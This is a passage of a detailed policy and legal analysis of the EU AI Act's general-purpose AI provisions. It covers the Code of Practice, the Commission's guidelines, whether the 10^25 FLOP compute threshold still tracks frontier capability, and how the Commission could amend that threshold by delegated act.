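According to recital 41 of the Omnibus, the EU legislators wanted the Commission to impose uniform conditions only where "strictly necessary". They thought this unnecessary for codes because codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity.

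The amendment also gave the Commission sole responsibility for assessing a code, which the AI Office and the Board previously did together. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, but the change reduces the member states' formal influence over whether a future version of the Code is judged adequate.

The Commission can no longer extend an adequate code to companies that refuse to sign it, but it kept a stronger power in Article 56(9), which the Omnibus did not change. If it finds a code inadequate, it can adopt common rules that bind every provider. That may give companies a reason to accept a demanding update to the Code, because the alternative could be rules they can't opt out of.

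### What neither text can do

Neither the guidelines nor the Code can change the 10^25 FLOP figure in Article 51(2). The Commission can change it only through a delegated act, to which the European Parliament and the Council can object. If the Commission wrote in new guidelines that it would apply the presumption only from 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would still be presumed under the Act to have high-impact capabilities. The provider might escape a fine because it had relied on the guidelines, but a court would not have to follow them.

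The two texts also can't exempt a class of models, such as all open-source models or all models from small companies. Under Article 52(2), each provider has to make its own case based on its model's "specific characteristics". Even the common rules in Article 56(9) could not create a class exemption, because they only implement the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

The Commission can, however, get quite close to granting an exemption by interpreting which compute counts towards the threshold. When it tells providers to leave out the compute used to train a distillation teacher, some models that would otherwise be above the threshold fall below it. This is legitimate as long as it is a reasonable reading of "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training". It would stop being legitimate if the exclusions grew so broad that they effectively raised the threshold, because the Commission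 would then be avoiding Parliament's and the Council's control over delegated acts.

The Commission can also choose not to enforce the Act, as its Service Desk FAQ suggests it will for most models below 10^25 FLOP, but that doesn't change a provider's duties.

### Arguments for and against soft law

Codes of practice were added to this part of the Act during the final negotiations. Neither Parliament nor the Council had suggested them in its own version of the law. In November 2023, the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed untested rules for the largest models and proposed codes of conduct instead, which they called "mandatory self-regulation".

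*The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an article on the drafts from March 2025, says that the EU at first distrusted soft law for technology companies because it seemed too weak, but has used it much more over the past decade. The article warns that the draft Code contained hidden policy choices. It proposes separate codes for intellectual property, transparency and risk mitigation, which would serve as a "living framework" that can develop with practice. The drafters partly did this by publishing three separate chapters.

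The main argument for soft law here is speed. The Commission took about three months to turn its consultation draft into final guidelines, whereas amending the Act takes much longer and can reopen other disputes. Soft law also suits technical details that few people would want Parliament to vote on, such as whether recomputed activations count towards training compute.

Gasiola is fairly optimistic about the Code for similar reasons. He thinks it could clarify some very vague duties and might serve as a benchmark for regulators even if many companies don't sign it. The Commission's use of gap analyses supports the second prediction, because it makes the Code relevant to companies that have rejected it.

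The main argument against soft law is that nobody is clearly responsible for it. Experts wrote the Code, companies decided whether to sign it, and the Commission and the Board found it adequate. Each can blame the others if a commitment turns out too weak or too strict. The Commission is clearly the author of the guidelines, but neither Parliament nor the Council can veto them. The lack of a veto matters little for a rule about rounding, but more for the rebuttal standard, which may decide whether a company has the extra duties at all.

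The responsibility problem seems to be more a reason to limit soft law than to abandon it. The Commission is right to use guidelines to explain how to count compute. But for choices that determine which companies are covered, it should use delegated acts instead of guidelines, because they are binding and more accountable.

In *From Code to Compliance*, Soder and Prović (2025) focus more on the Code's enforcement than on its legal form. They describe the Code as the first major attempt to turn general AI safety principles into enforceable measures, and expect its success to depend on political will and institutions' capacity to enforce it. Enforcement is particularly important for the Code because signatories get its benefits by promising to do certain things, and the system works only if somebody checks whether they did them.

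Soft law also needs interpreting, and the European Commission's October 2026 analysis of Commitment 8, which covers who manages risk inside a company, is an early example. The analysis concentrates on Measure 8.1, the measure that most needs clarification. It requires a provider to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

The analysis interprets the commitment much as a court would interpret legislation, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the measure. It then applies general principles of EU law, including proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have a practical effect. It also compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries and makes recommendations based on the results.

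This is a careful way to interpret a vague text, but a little strange for a voluntary one. Courts interpret legislation by its purpose because the legislators had the authority to pursue that purpose. A signatory agreed to particular words, and might object if officials used *effet utile* to find a duty in them that it had not noticed when it signed. Proportionality would protect it somewhat, particularly if it were a small company with too few staff to separate all four responsibilities.

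## Whether compute above the line indicates frontier capability

Under paragraph 39 of its guidelines, the European Commission assesses a rebuttal partly by treating the model's training compute, and how far that compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, as evidence of capability. This makes sense only if models above the line tend to be at the frontier, and models far above it are even more likely to be.

When the EU's negotiators agreed on the 10^25 FLOP threshold in 2023, training compute above it was a strong sign of frontier capability. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) finds only four notable models above the threshold at the end of that year. The connection has since weakened but not disappeared.

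### The case for compute

A developer can estimate compute before there is any model to test, which is the measure's main practical advantage. Compute is also hard to disguise from a regulator that can demand records. A company could make its model do badly on a benchmark, but a training run that occupies ten thousand chips for a month leaves invoices, electricity bills and logs.

Compute also correlates with capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Its method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time, so it can compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. The method used no information about compute, but estimated capability still rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute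 went with a similar gain in capability.

Researchers already disagreed in 2024 about how far regulators could rely on compute. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that it works as an initial filter. Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, disagreed in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that regulators who rely on thresholds overestimate how well anyone can predict what a model will be able to do at a given scale.

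These positions are fairly close, because a compute threshold can work as a filter even if it misclassifies many models, as long as somebody checks the results. But mistakes matter more under the AI Act than they would if the threshold only selected models for review, because a provider has the extra duties until its rebuttal succeeds.

### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It names another 22 that it believes are below that threshold but can't confidently rule out. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the list omits GPT-5 and everything released in 2026.

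Epoch AI looked for candidates among recent releases from the leading companies, models at the top of various leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. Where a developer had published enough detail, Epoch calculated compute from the size of the model and its data, or from the chips and training time. For many of the others, it estimated compute from benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models with known compute.

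The second method, inferring compute from benchmark scores, is imprecise. When Epoch AI tried it on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B above the line at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, when the real figure was below it at 7.9 × 10^24. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 entries as high-precision, with fourteen low-precision and ten speculative. The method also assumes that compute predicts capability, so entries estimated this way can't be used to test whether it does.

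Even so, the models on the list were a mixed group by mid-2025. They included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best models of the time, but also Inflection-2, a 2023 model that had long since fallen behind, and Aramco's Metabrain.

The AI Act could cover more or fewer than 33 models. One entry, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training, and some of the others may never have been available in the EU.

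Kumar and Manning forecast how the count will grow. They first project the total compute for AI, which they expect to rise about 4.1-fold a year, and assume that 30–40% of it goes into training models that companies release. They then divide that compute among large and small models in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023, when most of it went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. Running the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions gives these medians, with 90% ranges in brackets:

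| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP | New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two columns are running totals, so they may include models that companies have withdrawn. But the same pattern appears among new models alone. The medians imply about 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028, of which only about 15 would be within a factor of ten of the largest. If being within that range is a fair proxy for being at the frontier, about two-thirds of the year's new models above the line would be behind the frontier.

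The forecast matches past counts well, but this is a weak check because Kumar and Manning tested it on 2020 to 2023, years that also supplied data for the forecast. It did slightly better for 2024, when it gave 23 models and Epoch AI had counted 24. Because the source database contains only notable models, the medians are more likely to undercount all models than to overcount them. They don't forecast how many models the Act will cover, since some models will never reach the EU and the forecast excludes modified versions.

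A second forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), gives a similar result for 10^26 FLOP. It projects about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, or 10 if investment is unusually weak and 80 if it is unusually strong. It counts models by training run, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, count as one. The Commission distinguishes models in a similar way in paragraph 23.

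### How better methods change what 10^25 FLOP can buy

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Ho and colleagues estimate how fast this happens with a simple equation:

C = k · ln(F) + b

- **C** is the model's capability on their scale.
- **F** is its training compute in FLOP.
- **k** measures how much extra compute helps.
- **b** measures the quality of the methods, including the data.

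The estimates of k come from three generations of Meta's Llama models and average 0.168. Within each generation, Meta trained models of several sizes in much the same way, so differences in capability should come mostly from compute. The calculated value of b for the leading models rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, so the compute needed to reach a fixed capability fell roughly sixfold a year.

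The estimates are very uncertain. The first two Llama generations imply a fall of four- to fivefold a year, and the third implies twentyfold. The overall range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. The researchers were suspicious of the third-generation result but had no good reason to exclude it.

If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 would take about 5 × 10^22 three years later, which is below even the Commission's marker for general-purpose models. This probably overstates the change, because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. In an example with made-up numbers, using a mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. A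 yearly gain that is sixfold at the frontier may therefore be much smaller at 10^23.

Companies improve at different rates because they keep some methods secret and adopt others at different times. If they all improved at the same rate, the company with the most compute would still tend to have the best model, but a lead in methods can make up for a lot of compute. With k at 0.168, using ten times as much compute adds 0.39 units of capability, which better methods add in about sixteen months. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP and sixteen-month-old methods should therefore do about as well as one trained with 10^25 FLOP and current methods. The sixteen-month figure ranges from about nine to twenty months, depending on which Llama generation is used for the estimate.

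### Reasoning at the time of use

A model can also give better answers by using more compute after training. *Reasoning models* write out intermediate steps before they answer, check them, and sometimes switch approaches. Each extra token requires another pass through the model. Developers can also have a model attempt a problem several times and choose the best attempt.

A dense model with 200 billion parameters uses about 4 × 10^11 FLOP to generate each token, so a direct answer of 500 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about a hundred times as much, or 2 × 10^16 FLOP. Half a billion answers of that length would use about 10^25 FLOP, which equals the threshold, but none of that compute would count towards the model's training total.

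The training total partly reflects reasoning ability, because developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason well, and the compute for that counts. But reinforcement learning can add little to the total and still have a large effect. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), from the technology news site Radar Digital, gives figures that Anthropic released in December 2026 for three versions of its Claude Sonnet model. According to these figures, versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same *pretraining loss*, meaning they were about equally good at predicting text before reinforcement learning, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

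Combining Epoch AI's compute estimates with the scores from Ho and colleagues shows the same effect across companies:

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Capability score | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.60 | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.77 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.81 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 2.09 | No |
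| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | 2.22 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2.26 | Yes |
| o3-mini | Probably below 10^25 | 2.29 | Yes |
| o4-mini | Probably below 10^25 | 2.47 | Yes |
| o3 | Above 10^25 | 2.51 | Yes |

Among the first four models, scores rise with compute, allowing for the small difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This pattern is partly circular, because Epoch AI inferred some of the compute figures from benchmark scores. It no longer holds when reasoning models are included. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 0.41 higher than the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with about the same estimated compute. Based on the average k, a gain of that size would otherwise have required about eleven times as much training compute.

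Progress at the frontier also sped up in April 2024, when the best score on Epoch AI's capability index, a continuously updated version of the same method, began to rise about 90% faster. Epoch AI notes this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Reasoning models can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI didn't release its first, o1, until that September.

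### A near-frontier model that is probably below the line

OpenAI released o4-mini and o3 in April 2025. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o4-mini scores 0.04 less than o3 and 0.18 less than GPT-5, which came out that August. The frontier moved by about 0.55 units a year, which puts o4-mini less than a month behind o3 and about four months behind GPT-5. It also scored higher than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with more than six times the compute of the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

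Epoch AI thinks o4-mini probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, because it is small. Training compute also depends on the amount of data, but if o4-mini has the eight billion parameters that FIZ Karlsruhe cited, pre-training would have needed about 208 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, about thirteen times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. A very large amount of reinforcement learning could also have brought the total above 10^25 FLOP, but this seems unlikely for a cheap model.

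It is less certain whether o4-mini was "amongst the most advanced". Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, which suit this kind of model, and that no single number fully describes what a model can do. A small model is likely to store fewer facts and may perform worse on unusual tasks. Still, Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, and o4-mini was that close to the top, yet a regulator that looked only at compute would have overlooked it.

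### How much the excess is worth as evidence

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter points out that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models, so Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute. The commenter had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but now thinks some took less than a third of that. Anthropic may also have counted compute differently from the Commission, for instance by leaving out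 what was used to generate private synthetic data.

Some of the world's best models in 2026were therefore trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the line, and may not have exceeded the line at all. The two forecasts of how many models would pass 10^26 FLOP may also be too high, since one of the leading companies released most of its models below that level.

This makes a moderate excess nearly useless for telling the frontier from the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 models are above the line and 15 of them are among the most advanced:

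| Training compute | Most advanced models | Other models | Share that are most advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 × 10^25 FLOP | 1 | 29 | 3% |
| 2–10 × 10^25 FLOP | 9 | 31 | 23% |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| **All** | **15** | **65** | **19%** |

If the Commission knew only that a model was above the threshold, it would estimate a 19% chance that the model is among the most advanced. Knowing that the model's compute is five times the threshold raises this only to 23%, and even at more than ten times the threshold the chance is only one in two. Compute very slightly above the threshold is the most informative, because it makes a frontier model unlikely. These figures could easily be less favourable. If three more of the most advanced models had taken under 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the share in the first row would be 12%.

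The invented company with a model for twelve neglected languages told the Commission that its model was a marginal case because its compute was only 40% above the threshold. An official could now answer that a model with 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP may have used only a few times less compute than some leading Claude models. The company would then have to rely more on its benchmark forecasts, which were already the stronger part of its case.

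xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, or 46 times the threshold. If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls sixfold a year, a model trained in December 2026 could match Grok-3 with about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission may well have to assess models whose compute is still far above the threshold but whose capabilities are no longer at the frontier. It should at least consider when a provider trained its model before drawing any conclusion from how far the model exceeds the threshold. Paragraph 39 doesn't mention a model's age, but it allows the Commission to consider anything besides compute that affects capabilities, which could include better methods.

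### Verdicts on compute as a proxy

Researchers outside the companies have mostly accepted compute as a useful proxy but objected to a fixed figure. Epoch AI writes in its forecast that regulation based on compute would have to handle a large number of models or raise its threshold over time. Kumar and Manning describe compute as correlated with capability and easy to quantify, but warn that a static threshold could strain regulators and burden a growing number of developers. Hooker had stronger doubts, and the success of small reasoning models has supported her point that scale alone predicts abilities poorly.

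Companies have been more critical of the proxy itself. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan considers training compute an insufficient indicator of a model's capabilities because methods are improving so quickly, though he still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. He was writing about how AI companies might slow their own progress, but his reasoning also applies to the AI Act.

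Kaplan was responding to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Loss is an attractive measure because it reflects better methods as well as extra compute. It would also suit the Commission's procedure fairly well. Kaplan says it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, and providers are already allowed to submit such forecasts in a rebuttal.

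But loss also doesn't reflect changes made after pre-training. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, yet scored 137 on Anthropic's index while o3 scored 149. METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, without a matching acceleration in capabilities. Kaplan also worries that limits on pre-training alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic prefers to combine tests of finished models with evidence on whether they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to developing new AI. It also wants independent evaluators to have access to the companies' internal processes.

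Criticism in Europe has focused on the threshold's age. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, with tens of models expected to exceed it in the following months. During and after the 2025 consultation, lawyers and the research institute FIZ Karlsruhe had already questioned the use of compute, though mainly for the lower marker of 10^23 FLOP.

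The Commission considers compute an imperfect measure but "the most suitable approach at present". It says this about the 10^23 marker, where small companies need a simple test.

The answer works less well as a defence of how the Commission treats models above 10^25 FLOP. The legislators chose that threshold, so the Commission has to apply it whether or not compute is the most suitable measure. But in paragraph 39 the Commission chose, without being required to, to treat a larger excess as stronger evidence against a provider, at a stage when it has benchmark results or forecasts to look at instead. The same paragraph makes the weight of compute depend on how indicative it is. A provider can therefore use evidence such as Kaplan's figures and the estimates from Ho and colleagues to argue in its rebuttal that its compute is weak evidence of where its model ranks.

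## How the Commission could change the threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP figure without a new law from Parliament and the Council. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have done so or to have put a draft to public consultation.

### What Article 51(3) allows

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts to amend the thresholds and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators for high-impact capabilities. It must do this "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, given developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are mainly a reason to lower the threshold, but most people asking for a change want to raise it.

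The Commission could clearly replace 10^25 with 10^26 or add a capability test by delegated act, but it probably could not abolish the compute presumption. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a delegated act can change only the "non-essential" elements of a law, and Parliament or the Council could argue that the presumption is essential to how they chose to identify models with high-impact capabilities.

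### How long a change would take

Article 97 sets out the procedure for delegated acts. Together with the Commission's usual practice, it gives these steps:

1. The Commission consults experts from each member state. Recital 111 also expects the AI Office to consult scientists, industry and civil society.
2. It publishes a draft, normally for four weeks of public comment.
3. It adopts the act and sends it to Parliament and the Council at the same time.
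4. Each of them has three months to object, and either can extend this by another three months. If both say early on that they won't object, the act can enter into force sooner.

If the Commission published a draft on 1 February 2027 and adopted it on 1 April, the new figure could apply from early July, or from early October if Parliament or the Council asked for more time. Providers of models released before August 2025 have to comply by 2 August 2027. A July start could spare some of them from preparing for duties that an October start would remove soon after that deadline.

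Parliament needs a majority of all its members, 361 of 720, to object to an act. The Council needs a qualified majority, so France and Germany couldn't block an act by themselves. Neither institution can amend the act. If the Commission chose 10^26 and Parliament preferred 5 × 10^25, Parliament could only accept 10^26 or reject it and keep 10^25.

Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, though acts already in force would remain valid. Revoking it now would leave the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless either institution objects at least three months before the period ends.

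### Whether the Commission may wait

In EU legislation, "shall" normally creates a duty. In paragraph 29 of its guidelines, the Commission says it is "empowered" to adjust the thresholds, which sounds optional. In its General FAQ, it says it "must adjust this threshold when necessary", which is closer to the Act.

But the duty has no deadline, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains that the Commission may choose when to adopt such measures if the law doesn't specify a time. The Commission could add that deciding what is "necessary" takes judgement, and that the evidence is mixed. In Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in spring 2025 that large numbers of models had probably passed the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. He also said that the Chinese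 company DeepSeek had shown that a developer could reach frontier capabilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower it.

That justifies taking some time to study the question, but not waiting indefinitely. Under Article 51(3), the duty to amend the threshold depends on whether it still reflects the state of the art, not on whether a change is convenient. Recital 111 adds that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk, and a threshold that dozens of unremarkable models exceed is hard to describe as one.

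Under Article 265 of the same treaty, a member state could sue the Commission for failing to act. It would first have to call on the Commission to act and give it two months to respond. Sweden won a case like this in 2015. The Commission had missed a December 2013 deadline for delegated acts on how to identify hormone-disrupting chemicals in biocides, and the General Court rejected its argument that it needed to finish an impact assessment. The Commission didn't adopt the criteria until September 2017.

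A case about the AI Act would be harder to win, because without a deadline the government would have to prove that a change had become necessary. If the government won, the Commission would have to act but could still choose the figure. AI companies have even less chance, since private parties generally can't use Article 265 to demand a general rule. The Commission can therefore probably wait for some time, though its legal position gets weaker as the figure gets older.

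### What the Commission has done so far

Regnier said in spring 2025 that the threshold should change over time and that the Commission should supplement it with benchmarks and indicators of capability. In July, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states in September on its plans to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms.

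The Commission preferred to keep the update separate from its broader simplification of EU digital rules. That should have made the update quicker, because a delegated act doesn't need a vote in favour from either Parliament or the Council. But the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of that simplification, became law first, less than eight months after it was proposed, and left Article 51 unchanged.

In February 2026, the Commission put the procedural rules for enforcement first on its internal priority list, and it finished them in time for August. According to LexisNexis, the Commission also kept the threshold review on the list but set aside the criteria for systemic risk, though not necessarily for the whole year.

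If the Commission raises the compute threshold, it will have to rely more on designation to cover capable models below the new threshold, but it has put aside the criteria for designation.

According to Bertuzzi, the Commission still hadn't committed to an update by April, although experts and EU governments had urged one. He saw the issue as an early test of whether the rules can keep up with the market and still be predictable for companies. In May, the Commission said on its website that the threshold was under review.

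There was no visible progress on changing the threshold in the autumn. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) describes a discussion among member states on 18 November about the latest AI capabilities and the automation of AI research, but doesn't mention the threshold. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* doesn't mention it either. It reports that the panel met five days later and worked on evaluations and on particular risks, such as cyber-attacks and loss of control. Both summaries are short, so officials may have discussed the threshold without reporting it. The next Board meeting is due in early March 2027.

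### How different rules would sort the same models

The table shows which of five models would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities under four possible rules. It uses the compute estimates and capability scores from the previous section. The third rule is an example of a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute that xAI used for Grok-3. The fourth uses capability scores instead of compute and covers any model that scores within 0.2 units of GPT-5.

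| Model | 10^25 FLOP (now) | 10^26 FLOP | A tenth of Grok-3's compute | Close to GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | In | Out | Out | Out |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | In | Out | Out | Out |
| GPT-4.5 | In | Out | In | Out |
| Claude Opus 4 | In | In | In | Out |
| o4-mini | Probably out | Out | Out | In |

All three compute rules probably miss o4-mini, the only one of the five that was close to the frontier when GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

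### A higher figure

The simplest change is to raise the number. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called the current threshold too blunt and recommended that the Commission raise it to 10^26 FLOP before the duties began in August 2025.

Under Kumar and Manning's median forecast, this would reduce the number of models above the threshold at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and many newer models of similar size would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, so their providers would no longer need to rebut that presumption.

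Raising the threshold that far would also exclude some of the best models, including most of those that Anthropic released in 2026. Under the Commission's interpretation, their providers would no longer have to notify it, so the AI Office would have to find and designate the models itself. A smaller increase, for example to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, would be less likely to exclude the best models but would also exclude fewer old ones.

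Out-Law also considers a lower threshold to reflect what DeepSeek achieved, although no government or company seems to be campaigning for one. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 would cover it, but would also cover many models far from the frontier.

### A capability benchmark

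The Commission could instead presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if it reaches a certain score. The Joint Research Centre's external study by Hobbhahn and colleagues already provides a method, and Regnier's statement suggests that the Commission is open to the idea. Of the five models in the table, only o4-mini would have reached such a score in August 2025.

The industry paper also proposes a capability test, but as an "optional alternative" to compute. If providers could choose whether to use the test, it would only exempt models, because a company above the compute threshold would use it when its model scored badly, and no company below the threshold would volunteer.

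The paper suggests measuring six areas, including scientific reasoning, long-context reasoning, software engineering and the ability to plan and act autonomously. It argues that a modified model should count as no more capable than the original if it scores the same or lower in a majority of relevant areas. A test for high-impact capabilities shouldn't use this rule, because a model could be far better than the original at software engineering and autonomous action, the two areas that probably matter most for cyber-attacks, and still count as no more capable because it was no better at the other four.

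Even this paper accepts that benchmarks don't yet give companies enough legal certainty, because models soon reach the top scores, new tests keep replacing old ones and there is no standard way to run them. The Article 97 procedure makes this worse, because a single delegated act can spend six months with Parliament and the Council, so the six-monthly updates that Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend would hardly be possible. The Commission would do better to put a method in the act, such as comparison with the best model of the previous year, so that the required score could rise without a new act each time.

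A benchmark also can't give the early warning that compute does, so it is best used alongside compute. The Commission could then raise the compute threshold so that the presumption no longer covers older models, and use the benchmark to cover efficient ones like o4-mini. It could make both changes in the same delegated act, so that frontier models don't lose the compute presumption before the benchmark one takes effect.

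### A threshold that moves with the frontier

Erben and colleagues come closest to proposing a moving threshold, because they want compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. One way to do this is to set the threshold at a fixed fraction of the compute used in the largest training run. That would fit the Commission's view that high-impact capabilities are not a fixed level, and older models would fall below the threshold without anyone having to file a rebuttal.

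Companies would find it hard to plan around a threshold that depended on their competitors' compute, because a provider has to notify the Commission before training and wouldn't know that figure. The Commission could solve this by publishing a threshold each January that applied to every training run started that year.

A harder problem is that one company could move the threshold for everyone. If a developer used 5 × 10^27 FLOP to train a single model, a threshold set at one tenth of the largest training run would rise to 5 × 10^26, and nearly all its competitors' models would fall below it, however capable they were. Using the average of the ten largest runs would reduce this effect but not remove it.

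The Commission would also need to trust the reported figures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers ask the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers claim, including about compute. Every compute threshold needs such checks, but with a moving threshold, a false figure from one company would change the duties of others.

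### The same figure with easier rebuttals

Finally, the Commission could keep 10^25 FLOP and make it easier for weaker models to leave the class. Bertuzzi reported that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who helped to draft the Code, supported both revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already has one in Article 52(2), so they presumably wanted one that works better in practice. Nobody prominent seems to have proposed easier rebuttals as a substitute for a new figure, but rebuttals are the only option providers will have until the Commission changes the figure.

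This would be the quickest option, because the Commission could do most of it by revising its guidelines, without giving Parliament or the Council a chance to object. It could name the benchmarks it wants, choose a reference model, drop the word "manifestly" and promise a decision within a set period, such as two months. A company with a model no better than GPT-4 could then file a few pages of test results and expect a quick acceptance.

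No models would be added or removed automatically. The main objection is the extra work for the AI Office. It would also be using a procedure that the legislators reserved for exceptional cases to correct a threshold they told the Commission to keep up to date.
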